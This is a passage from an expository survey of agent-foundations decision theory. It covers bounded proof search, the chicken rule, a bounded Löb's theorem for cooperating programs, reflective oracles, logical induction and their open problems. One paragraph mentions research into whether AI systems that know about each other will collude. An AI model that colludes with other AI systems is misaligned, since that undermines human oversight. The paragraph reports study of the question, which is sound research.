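1. Search through proofs until there is at least one payoff for every action. Let L be the length of the longest proof found.
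2. Search through all proofs shorter than 10ᴸ. If one of them shows that A() ≠ a for some action a, return a.
3. Otherwise, return the action with the highest payoff found in step 1.

Step 2 is the chicken rule with a limit. Nesov's version without an oracle also had a limit, but the programmer had to know in advance how long the direct proofs would be. This agent instead computes the limit from the proofs it has found.

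Suppose action 1 pays 5 and action 2 pays 10, but the first proof the agent finds for action 2 gives a payoff of 0. That proof must refer to U, so L is probably at least the length of U's source code. In such a simple world, the direct proof that action 2 pays 10 is much shorter than 10ᴸ. Together the two proofs yield a short proof of A() ≠ 2, so in step 2 the agent takes an action that PA proves it does not take. This cannot happen if PA is sound, so the agent never finds the misleading proof in step 1.

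A reader asked why the second limit has to grow so fast, when L + 1 seemed to be enough. Slepnev agreed that L + 1 should work in practice, and said he used 10ᴸ for reassurance and to make the agent easier to reason about. A better reason, from another reply, is that with L + 1 an action could have two proofs of different payoffs, of lengths L and L + 10, and it would be unclear why the shorter one deserved more trust. With 10ᴸ, a conflicting proof has to be enormously longer. The agent creates this gap by being ready to act against any conflicting proof closer in length.

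The method fails if a spurious proof is exponentially shorter than the direct one. Slepnev had found no decision problem where this happens but expected that someone could construct one. The agent also searches forever if some action has no provable payoff. The argument that it chooses correctly depends on how U is written, so it may fail if an equivalent program replaces U. Slepnev accepted this because "equivalent" here only means that two programs return the same value, and a decision theory should not treat all such worlds alike.

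A day later Slepnev posed the limited predictor problem, crediting much of the work to Dai. In this version of Newcomb's problem, the predictor runs the agent for N steps. If the agent has not finished by then, the predictor assumes it will take both boxes.

An agent with a halting oracle solves this problem if N is large enough, because the oracle does the searching and answers at once, which keeps the agent's own run short. Without an oracle, the agent can fail however large N is. Suppose N is a random number with a million binary digits. It has no description much shorter than that, so the predictor's code takes up about a million bits, and so does any proof that quotes it. Searching all texts of that length takes about 2^1,000,000 steps, which is at least N, so the predictor has timed out by the time the agent finds the proof it needs.

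The agent can succeed if N is huge but has a short definition, such as a tower of powers of ten. Slepnev gave the agent a bound g(L) on its own running time, where L is the length of the direct proof. The agent then looks for proofs of "if A() = a and A finishes within g(L) steps, then U() = u". Checking all proofs shorter than 10ᴸ takes a number of steps that is doubly exponential in L, so the agent wins if N is larger than that, such as a triple exponential. Slepnev concluded that a program can control facts about itself other than its output. It could decide to waste time, or to stop after an even number of steps, if the payoff depended on it.

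### How long is a proof about one's own choice?

PA can prove what a limited agent does, so only the length of such proofs protects the agent from spurious implications. Fallenstein estimated that the obvious proof, which traces the agent's run, takes at least about n² symbols for a run of n steps. Fallenstein was unsure of the exact rate but would have been surprised if it were worse than polynomial. An agent that checks sᴸ texts runs for at least sᴸ steps, so by this estimate the proof takes at least about s²ᴸ symbols, while the agent checks only proofs of up to L symbols.

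A proof about the result of a long search can be much shorter than the search itself. A reader of *A model of UDT without proof limits* pointed to work on partial consistency, the claim that a system has no proof of a contradiction that is n symbols long or shorter. The set theory ZF proves this claim about itself for every n, and the length of the proof is only polynomial in n, although there are exponentially many texts to rule out. A system can therefore prove as much of its own consistency as a limited agent might need, but the proofs get longer as n grows.

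Another reader asked how a predictor could predict such an agent's action. If the predictor could prove A() = 1 in a few steps, the agent could find the same proof, conclude that A() ≠ 2, and take both boxes. Slepnev replied that the predictor may have stronger axioms, as in "agent simulates predictor", so a statement can have a short proof from the predictor's axioms but only long proofs from the agent's.

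The gap in length can also work against the agent. *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* gives a bounded version of the bet on PA's consistency, with a search limit of n. Every proof that action 1 pays 10 is longer than n, while the misleading proof that it pays 0 has a length of order log n. The misleading proof can be this short because it doesn't trace the search. It uses the fact that if the agent took action 1, the search must have succeeded, and n appears in it only as a number in the agent's code, which takes about log n digits to write. Raising the limit makes the imbalance worse. If n goes from a million to a billion, the misleading proof grows by three digits wherever n appears, while every proof that action 1 pays 10 is now longer than a billion symbols.

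### Löb's theorem with a length limit

Whether limited FairBots can cooperate also depends on short proofs about long searches. Critch and colleagues call FairBot with a limit of k characters DUPOC(k), for "defect unless proof of cooperation". When two of them meet, each seems to need a proof that the other finds a proof that the first finds a proof, and so on, which would never fit into k characters. Some 100 computer science graduate students and faculty discussed the question, and about 95% of them guessed that the search would fail and the programs would defect.

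The usual form of Löb's theorem cannot settle this, because it gives no information about the length of proofs. Andrew Critch proved a version that does in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016), and published it in a journal as *A Parametric, Resource-Bounded Generalization of Löb's Theorem* (2019). The later paper with Dennis and Russell states a simpler form. Let p[k] be a statement about a number k, and let f be an increasing computable function that grows faster than the logarithm of k. Suppose the proof system proves, for all k above some number k₁:

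(p[k] has a proof of at most f(k) characters) → p[k].

Then there is a threshold k₂ such that the system proves p[k] for all k above k₂.

This form assumes that the system can prove any m-character proof valid with a second proof whose length is at most proportional to m. In general, if the second proof has length e(m), then f(k) must eventually exceed e(c log k) for every constant c. The longer these second proofs are, the higher the agents' limit on proof length must be. The system must also allow abbreviations, so that it does not have to write out long expressions every time.

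The proof follows the Santa Claus argument, with a budget for length. Below, "short" means no longer than a suitable multiple of log k.

1. Let Ψ be a sentence equivalent to "if Ψ has a short proof, then p[k]".
2. Suppose Ψ has a short proof. The system can check that proof and combine the result with Ψ to prove p[k]. For large k this fits within f(k) characters, so p[k] is true by assumption.
3. So if Ψ has a short proof, p[k] is true. That is Ψ itself, and the system has now proved it for all large k at once.
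4. For any particular k, the proof of Ψ consists of this general argument and the digits of k. It is therefore short, and p[k] follows.

To apply the theorem to two copies of DUPOC(k), let p[k] be "DUPOC(k) cooperates with DUPOC(k)" and f(k) = k. If a proof of p[k] fits within k characters, the program finds it and cooperates, so the theorem's condition holds. The two programs therefore cooperate for large enough k. DUPOC(k) also cooperates with a broad class of other programs, roughly those that always cooperate with any program whose cooperation is easy to verify. It does not cooperate with an opponent whose code is too complex to analyse within k characters, even if that opponent would have cooperated.

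Pavel Pudlák had already studied consistency statements with length limits. Critch explains in *The Problem of IndignationBot, Part 4* that these results would have given a fairly quick proof if the agents' code didn't often refer to the lengths of proofs about the agents themselves. Most of the new work went into getting around this problem.

A variant closer to modal UDT cooperates if it proves "if I cooperate, my opponent cooperates". Two such programs cooperate with each other for large k. Suppose a proof of mutual cooperation has at most k/2 characters. Adding a fixed number c of characters turns it into a proof of the conditional, which fits within the limit of k characters if k is at least 2c. Both programs then cooperate, so the theorem applies with f(k) = k/2, rounded down.

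The bounded theorem also produces spurious proofs. Critch and colleagues describe a program that defects if it proves "if I cooperate, my opponent defects", and otherwise cooperates. They say that it and CooperateBot both cooperate when they play each other, but their own theorem implies that the program defects for large k. If there is a proof of at most k/2 characters that the program defects, a few more lines prove "if I cooperate, my opponent defects", because "I cooperate" is false. The program would find this longer proof and defect. A short proof that the program defects would therefore make it defect, and the theorem then implies that it does defect when k is large. The argument doesn't depend on the opponent, so for each opponent the program defects once k is large enough. This is the same error as in the problem with the two bills, but this program needs no oracle.

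### Which results survive the limit?

Less is public about modal UDT with a limited proof search. Fallenstein, Easwaran and Soares proved a bounded version of the optimality theorem. When presenting the version with an oracle, Fallenstein described the bounded one as more complicated and promised to post it later, but no full proof seems to have appeared.

The argument with an oracle suggests what a bounded version needs. Only one step in that argument depends on how far the agent searches. In that step, the agent must prove from the true table of payoffs that its best action leads to the best outcome, and in a bounded version this proof must fit within the limit. If the universe contains a copy of the agent, the proof may have to include the limit itself, but that adds only as many symbols as the limit has digits. A limit doesn't affect the other steps, which rely on soundness and on the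 agent trying the best outcomes first. The theorem would still not cover the limited predictor problem, because there the payoff also depends on how long the agent takes.

A more practical loss is that we can no longer calculate outcomes level by level, because provability logic ignores the length of proofs. For example, FairBot can play against its mirror image, which defects if it proves that FairBot defects and otherwise cooperates. With unlimited searches in PA, FairBot cooperates and its opponent defects at level 0, where every box is true. Both tests fail at level 1 and every later level, so FairBot actually defects and its opponent cooperates. With searches limited to k characters, Critch and colleagues could only conjecture the same result.

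They considered an argument from symmetry. Swapping "cooperate" and "defect" turns each program into the other, so it should turn the proof one program needs into the proof the other needs. Then the searches either both succeed or both fail. If both succeeded, FairBot would cooperate with a program that defects, which soundness rules out. So both should fail, as they do without a limit. But the swap leaves the proof checker inside each program unchanged, so the two programs are not perfect mirror images.

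Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, specify a concrete proof system and settle this match with a transposition argument. They then wrote the whole framework in Lean 4, a programming language and proof checker, which has checked every outcome they report. Where an outcome depends on an open question about proof length, the checked theorem states that dependence. They believe this is the first such treatment of programs with limited resources that read each other's code. They want to know whether AI systems that know something about one another will collude, and they also study programs that receive only partial information about their opponents.

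*Math for AI safety* (2026), a survey for mathematicians, reports a Lean 4 formalisation with an automated pipeline that writes proofs that pairs of programs cooperate. The bounded theorem guarantees cooperation only for "large" k, and this kind of automation could help determine how large k must be. In 2022 Critch and colleagues listed as an open problem a version of provability logic that tracks proof lengths, which would let a computer calculate the k required for each match. They also asked for a bounded PrudentBot, though they thought existing methods might be enough to build one.

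Another problem on their list was to write DUPOC with a heuristic proof search and run it against itself on an ordinary computer. They conjectured that the two copies would halt and cooperate. A theorem checked in Lean does not test this conjecture, because Lean verifies a proof about the programs without running their proof searches.

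## Why did researchers turn from proofs to probabilities?

Limiting the length of proofs gives an agent that a computer could run in principle, but the agent still either finds a proof of a payoff or learns nothing about it. Between about 2012 and 2018, researchers at MIRI and their collaborators turned increasingly to agents that assign probabilities to mathematical statements they have neither proved nor refuted.

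The turn to probabilities was partly a return to the starting point, since Dai's 2009 theory already relied on them. They came from a "mathematical intuition subroutine" that Dai left unspecified, and proof search was a substitute for it. The two lines of work also overlapped. Demski proposed a way to assign probabilities to logical statements in 2012, two years before Fallenstein proved the optimality theorem for modal UDT. Benson-Tilsen analysed the chicken rule in 2014 and co-wrote the main paper on logical induction in 2016.

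### The reasons they gave

The most practical complaint was that the agent needs a proof of what its action leads to. Soares and Fallenstein call this "problematic in stochastic environments". If the probabilities are known, the programmer can write the average payoff into the universe program, but they usually aren't. The agent then treats an action that almost certainly yields 10 as no better than one it knows nothing about, because it can't prove what either leads to.

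Soares and Fallenstein found the halting oracle "forgivable" in a definition that nobody is meant to run. Their 2014 technical agenda for MIRI, *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, defends such idealisations with an example from chess. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no mere machine could play chess, because chess moves, unlike steps in a calculation, do not follow necessarily from what came before. Claude Shannon's 1950 account of searching a tree of possible moves showed what a chess program would have to do, even though no computer can build the whole tree.

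But the oracle also removes the difficulty of thinking, which a theory of choice has to explain. The agenda gives the example of a ball dropped into a box that contains a complicated machine with two exits. Standard probability theory allows a reasoner to be unsure which machine is in the box, but it assumes that anyone who knows the machine also knows where the ball will come out. A real reasoner could know every part of the machine and still be unsure which exit the ball will take. This is called logical uncertainty, and according to the agenda "almost all practical reasoning" involves it. The agenda is about AI systems more capable than people, which would have to reason this way about the effects of their own plans.

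*Embedded Agency* makes a similar point about idealised models in general. A theorist can argue that it doesn't matter whether anyone can run a model, but sometimes the feature that makes a model impossible to run also makes it "too dissimilar from the phenomenon we are interested in".

A third reason was the chicken rule. An agent that uses it seems to be "deliberately sabotaging its own self-knowledge", as Benson-Tilsen put it. This may be unavoidable for agents that know every consequence of their beliefs, and the paper gives this as a reason to study agents that don't. It also describes pure deduction as a simplification that made the analysis easier. The goal was always to understand agents that reason under uncertainty.

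Researchers also hoped that logical uncertainty would help with counterfactuals. An agent that hasn't yet worked out what a program returns can consider several possible outputs without contradicting anything it knows. Soares and Fallenstein thought it plausible that a theory of such reasoning would clarify what would follow if an algorithm returned something other than its actual output.

By 2015 provability logic had yielded an optimality theorem, but also evil problems and a pair of worlds in which no single modal decision theory can win both. Researchers may also have concluded that the approach was unlikely to yield much more, but this is an inference, and the papers quoted above give other reasons. In 2019 *Embedded Agency* described logic as the best tool for thinking about self-reference and probability as the best tool for thinking about decisions, and said that the two do not combine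 as well as one might expect. On this view, proof-based agents had logic but also needed probability.

### Why ordinary probability is not enough

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) distinguishes two ways to be unsure about what a computer will output. The output may depend on an unseen coin toss, which thinking harder won't reveal, or on whether the 87,653rd digit of π is even, which one can work out just by thinking.

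Probability theory does not allow uncertainty about mathematical statements that can be proved or disproved. Under its laws, if A implies B, then B is at least as probable as A. Let φ be the statement that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. If φ is true, then "1 + 1 = 2" implies φ, so a perfect reasoner must be at least as sure of φ as of 1 + 1 = 2. If φ is false, the same argument applies to its negation. The statistician I. J. Good had recognised the problem by 1950.

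One standard approach, which Haim Gaifman introduced in 1964, assigns probabilities to complete theories, each of which settles every statement without contradiction. The probability of a statement is the total probability of the theories that contain it. This allows uncertainty about statements that PA leaves open, such as its own consistency. It doesn't allow uncertainty about the digits of π, because PA settles those, so every complete theory that extends PA agrees about them.

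A reasoner with limited time could approximate this by considering every assignment of truth values that looks consistent so far and discarding each one when it finds a contradiction. It would still need a prior, the probabilities it starts with. The agenda by Soares and Fallenstein reviews several proposals. Marcus Hutter and colleagues defined a prior with desirable properties in 2013, but Will Sawin and Demski showed that year that no computer can even approximate it. Soares and Fallenstein found neither Demski's 2012 prior nor the one Christiano proposed in 2014 fully satisfactory.

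Starting with a rough prior and updating it on each new theorem does not work either. By Gödel's first incompleteness theorem, no computable assignment of probabilities is consistent with everything that follows from a theory as rich as PA. *Embedded Agency* explains that a computable prior therefore contains no correct hypothesis. As more theorems come in, the probabilities can swing forever without approaching reasonable values.

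### Oracles that answer at random

A halting oracle can answer questions about ordinary programs, but not in general about programs that use the same oracle. This limits agents that use the oracle to predict each other. In Matching Pennies, two players each choose heads or tails. The first wins if the choices match, and the second wins if they differ. If both were deterministic and could predict each other perfectly, each would make the winning choice, which is impossible because only one player can win.

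Proof-based agents avoid the contradiction because they only ask what PA proves about the other player, and often it proves nothing useful. Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015), in *Reflective Oracles*, avoid it by letting the oracle answer some questions at random. The oracle receives a program M, which may itself use the oracle, and a number p. It must then follow three rules:

- If M returns 1 with probability greater than p, the oracle answers 1.
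- If M returns 1 with probability less than p, the oracle answers 0.
- If the probability is exactly p, the oracle may answer either way, at random.

An oracle is called reflective if it follows these rules for every such program that is certain to halt with output 0 or 1, and the paper proves that one exists. A program can query the oracle about whether it will itself return 1 with probability above ½, then return the opposite of the answer. If the oracle always answered 1, the program would always return 0, and the answer would be wrong. Always answering 0 would fail for the same reason. But if the oracle answers 1 with probability ½, the program also returns 1 with probability exactly ½, and the third rule permits the random answer.

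An agent can use the oracle to choose between actions 0 and 1. Let u₀ and u₁ be the utilities of the two actions, on a scale from 0 to 1. The agent writes a program E that returns 1 with probability

(u₁ − u₀ + 1) / 2,

and asks the oracle whether this probability is above ½. It is above ½ exactly when action 1 is better, so the agent takes the action that the oracle names. Suppose action 0 pays $20 and action 1 pays $15, with utilities of 1 and 0.75. E then returns 1 with probability 0.375, so the oracle answers 0 and the agent takes the $20. The utilities may depend on other agents that use the same oracle, in which case they become expected utilities.

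When several of these agents play a game, they always reach a Nash equilibrium. In Matching Pennies, for example, each plays heads half the time. Every Nash equilibrium of a game also corresponds to some reflective oracle. Classical game theory treats players as separate from the rest of the world, but these agents are ordinary parts of it.

However, these agents follow causal decision theory, so they defect against an exact copy in the Prisoner's Dilemma. The agent could instead consider changing the oracle's answer to the question about its own choice wherever that question comes up. This version cooperates with an exact copy, but not with an equivalent program written differently, a case that proof search can handle. The modified oracle may no longer be reflective, so the change does not carry over to logically related questions.

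Reflective oracles also do not solve the original problem of logical uncertainty. *Embedded Agency* notes that agents using them still need unlimited computing power, and so know every consequence of their beliefs.

### Beliefs as market prices

Logical induction, the subject of the 2016 paper, addresses that problem. It starts from a classic argument for the laws of probability. If someone's probabilities break those laws, a bookmaker can offer them a set of bets, called a Dutch book, that is certain to lose them money. But a bookmaker who knows one more logical fact than the bettor can do the same, so only a reasoner who knows all of logic is completely safe. Garrabrant and colleagues require their reasoner to be safe only from betting strategies that a computer can generate efficiently.

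"Logical Induction" treats the reasoner's probabilities as prices in a market. A share in a statement pays $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false, so a probability of 30% means that anyone can buy or sell a share for 30 cents. Each day, a theorem prover publishes more theorems and the reasoner sets new prices. A trader is a strategy for buying and selling shares in response to the prices. It is efficient if its running time on day n grows no faster than some fixed power of n.

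A trader exploits the market if the possible value of its holdings grows without limit while its possible losses stay below some fixed amount. "Possible" means compatible with the theorems published so far. The reasoner is a *logical inductor* if no efficient trader exploits its prices.

For example, suppose that no efficient method predicts distant digits of π, and that on day n the theorem prover has not yet reached the nth digit. If a share in "the nth digit of π is a 7" usually cost 5 cents on day n, a trader could keep buying. About one share in ten would pay $1, so each would be worth 10 cents on average. The trader could limit its risk by never holding more than one unsettled share at a time, and its profits would still grow forever. If the price were usually 20 cents, a trader could profit by selling. A logical inductor's price on day n must therefore approach 10 cents as n grows.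 Once the prover works out a particular digit, the price for that digit moves towards $1 or $0.

Traders can correct the prices without understanding the statements. If a statement costs 30 cents and its negation costs 40, a trader can buy both for 70 cents and is sure to receive $1. If a price kept swinging between two values forever, a trader could buy low and sell high. The prices of a logical inductor therefore converge, and their limits satisfy the laws of probability.

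A similar argument covers statements that PA can never settle. Suppose PA does not refute φ, but the price of φ falls towards zero. A trader can buy one share for at most 50 cents, another for at most 25 cents, and so on, halving the limit each time. It never spends more than $1 in total, but the number of shares it holds grows without bound. Because PA never refutes φ, all the shares might pay out, so the trader exploits the market. The limiting price must therefore be above zero, and if PA does not prove φ either, it must also be below $1.

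This applies to the consistency of PA. In the earlier bet on it, an agent that assigns consistency a probability p can value the risky action at 10p, and would prefer it to the safe action, worth 5, if p were above ½. The theorem guarantees only that p does not reach 0 or 1, so p may still be too low for the agent to prefer the risky action.

The market can also price statements about its own prices, such as "my price on day n is below 50 cents". If traders bought whenever this statement was true and sold whenever it was false, no price would be stable. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore require each trader's orders to change continuously with the price, which ensures that a stable set of prices exists. For this statement, the price settles close to 50 cents. Like the random answers of a reflective oracle, this solution replaces a yes or no with a probability.

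*A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) lists twelve properties that a good reasoner about logic should have, many of them from earlier literature. It also gives an algorithm for a logical inductor that an ordinary computer could run in principle. Garrabrant and colleagues designed the inductor to meet only two of the properties, computability and resistance to efficient traders, and the other ten follow from these.

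Unlike proof search, logical induction gives the agent graded beliefs, which improve with more computation and can reflect a pattern before anyone proves it. It also needs no oracle. But "Logical Induction" (2016) calls the algorithm "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". It is extremely slow, and there is no computable bound on how long its beliefs take to become good. No one can direct it to work on the question a decision depends on, either.

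### Old problems in a new form

An agent can use these probabilities to choose by working out the expected payoff of each action on the assumption that it takes that action. The probability of a payoff u given action a is

P(U() = u and A() = a) / P(A() = a).

An action's expected payoff, conditional on the agent taking it, is zero divided by zero if the agent is certain that it won't take the action. Benson-Tilsen had already pointed this out in 2014. A proof-based agent that can rule out an action can prove anything about that action's payoff, whereas a probabilistic agent can't assign it a payoff. Having the agent immediately take any action it assigns probability zero, as the chicken rule would suggest, may not help much. In an earlier probabilistic logic by Christiano and colleagues, this might only raise the probability to an infinitesimal.

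Even if no probability is exactly zero, the agent can still be misled. In *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory*, Garrabrant returned to the choice between a $5 bill and a $10 bill. On each day, an agent takes the bill with the higher expected payoff according to a logical inductor. Suppose one trader starts with most of the money in the market and makes two conditional bets:

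- If the agent takes the $5, it will receive 5.
- If the agent takes the $10, it will receive 0.

A conditional bet is called off if its condition turns out to be false. The trader is rich enough to set the prices, so the agent takes the $5. The trader's bet about taking the $5 is then correct, and its bet about taking the $10 is called off. The trader loses nothing and can repeat the bets the next day, so there is a logical inductor with which the agent ends up always taking the $5. As with a spurious proof, a wrong belief about the $10 bill prevents the agent from ever testing that belief.

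In the discussion of the post, Slepnev objected that modal UDT solves this problem without a chicken rule, so the fault seemed to lie in the approximation rather than the ideal. Sam Eisenstat agreed that ideas from provability could handle this example. If the inductor respects the rules of propositional logic and gives probability 1 to everything already proved, the agent takes the $10. But Eisenstat regarded the example as an illustration, and was mainly interested in problems where the agent lacks the time to prove the payoffs and has to generalise from experience.

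The usual remedy is forced exploration, in which the agent takes any action whose probability it puts below some small number ε. This is the chicken rule for graded beliefs. In the two-bill problem, the agent then learns to take the $10 on all but a small fraction of days. But it sometimes takes an action it considers bad, which could be disastrous if the stakes are high. The proof-based chicken rule doesn't have this problem, because a sound proof system never triggers it.

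Exploration can also mislead an agent, because an action taken unpredictably may have different consequences from the same action taken routinely. *Embedded Agency* gives the example of someone applying to be a security guard, whose interviewer is an excellent judge of character. A rare, random theft might go well because the interviewer could not have foreseen it, but the interviewer would not hire an applicant who was generally willing to steal.

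Garrabrant's post gives a version of Newcomb's problem with the same flaw. The agent takes either a $5 or a $10 bill and receives its value, plus 100 times the probability that its own logical inductor assigns to it taking the $5. An agent that reliably took the $5 would receive about 105, and one that reliably took the $10 would receive about 10. But the agent can look up the probability before it chooses, and exploring does not change that probability, so taking the $10 always gives 5 more. The agent therefore learns to take the $10 nearly every time and misses the large reward. This is much like "agent simulates predictor", where the agent also treats a prediction it can compute as fixed. For the same reason, an exploring agent learns to defect against an opponent of similar power that tries to imitate it.

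The post's second obstacle concerns policies. A powerful predictor knows everything relevant except one random bit, which the agent can see. The agent again receives the value of the bill it takes. If the bit is 1, the agent also receives 100 times the probability the predictor assigns to the agent taking the $5 when the bit is 0.

| Policy | Payoff if the bit is 0 | Payoff if the bit is 1 | Average |
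|---|---|---|---|
| Always take the $10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Take the $5 if the bit is 0, the $10 if it is 1 | 5 | 110 | 57.5 |

An updateless agent would choose the second policy before looking at the bit, but an agent that uses a logical inductor looks first and takes the $10 either way. If the bit is 0, the prediction is worth nothing to it, and if the bit is 1, it can no longer affect what it would have done if the bit had been 0. Garrabrant compares this to keeping a secret, where it can be worth accepting a small loss to behave the same way whether or not one has something to hide.

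An ordinary Bayesian agent could go back to its prior and choose a policy from there, but a logical inductor has no such prior. It is also unclear how far back an agent should go when the uncertainty is logical. Suppose a digit of π replaces the coin in counterfactual mugging, so that the predictor asks for money if the digit is even and would have paid if it were odd. Handing over the money seems reasonable if the digit is the trillionth but foolish if it is the third, which many people know is 4, and there is no obvious cutoff between the two cases.

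Logical induction did not fulfill the hope for better counterfactuals either. Garrabrant and colleagues note that in 1993 a mathematician could say what would follow if Fermat's last theorem were false, such as the existence of certain unusual elliptic curves. A year later the theorem had a proof, and in classical logic everything now follows from its falsity. A logical inductor probably has sensible beliefs about such a supposition before the proof appears. In the limit it gives the supposition probability zero, and Garrabrant and colleagues could not guarantee that its beliefs conditional on the supposition are reasonable. They list this as an open problem and cite Soares and Fallenstein's argument that an agent faces it whenever it compares its options.

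### What proofs are still good for

The older agents are still useful for studying the many problems that the change to probabilities didn't solve. In 2019, three years after logical induction, *Embedded Agency* still used an agent that searches for proofs as its worked example of why an agent might take the $5. The agent's misleading belief can then be traced exactly to Löb's theorem, rather than to a poor estimate or too little data.

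In their 2014 agenda, Soares and Fallenstein made a similar case about a related problem, how an agent can trust a successor more intelligent than itself. They argued that studying it in formal logic was useful even if real agents will use probabilities, because many of the obstacles from Gödel's theorems had reappeared in early probabilistic logics, and simple logical models had led to partial solutions that researchers were extending to probabilities.

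Proof-based agents are also much easier to analyse. The level-by-level method gives the exact action of a modal agent in a few lines. In the discussion of *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory*, Eisenstat said that the behaviour of logical inductors is hard to work out precisely, so researchers often consider a worst case, such as a hostile trader with most of the money. This makes it less clear whether a failure is typical. Eisenstat expected problems found this way to correspond to real ones, but said the question was difficult. Eisenstat also did not expect the solutions to carry over easily from provability, because learning from experience seemed to be a different kind of problem that would need new ideas.

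MIRI, which had supported much of this research, announced in January 2024 that it would prioritize policy and public communication over technical research. Work on both approaches has continued elsewhere. Recent papers on the proof-based approach mostly study cooperation between programs. Demski compared Löb's theorem with Payor's lemma in 2025, and Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues published a computer-checked theory of programs that read each other's code in 2026. Modal UDT, a general theory of choice, gets less attention.

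*Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) extends the probabilistic approach based on reflective oracles. It constructs a class of strategies for players who learn about one another during a game, in which each player can give some probability to what the others actually do. Such players eventually come close to a Nash equilibrium. Some reflective oracles are limit-computable, meaning that a computer can approach their answers by revising its guesses, though it may never be possible to tell when it has finished. According to the paper, this makes a real-world counterpart "at least distantly plausible", but there is no good justification for assuming that all the players use the same oracle.
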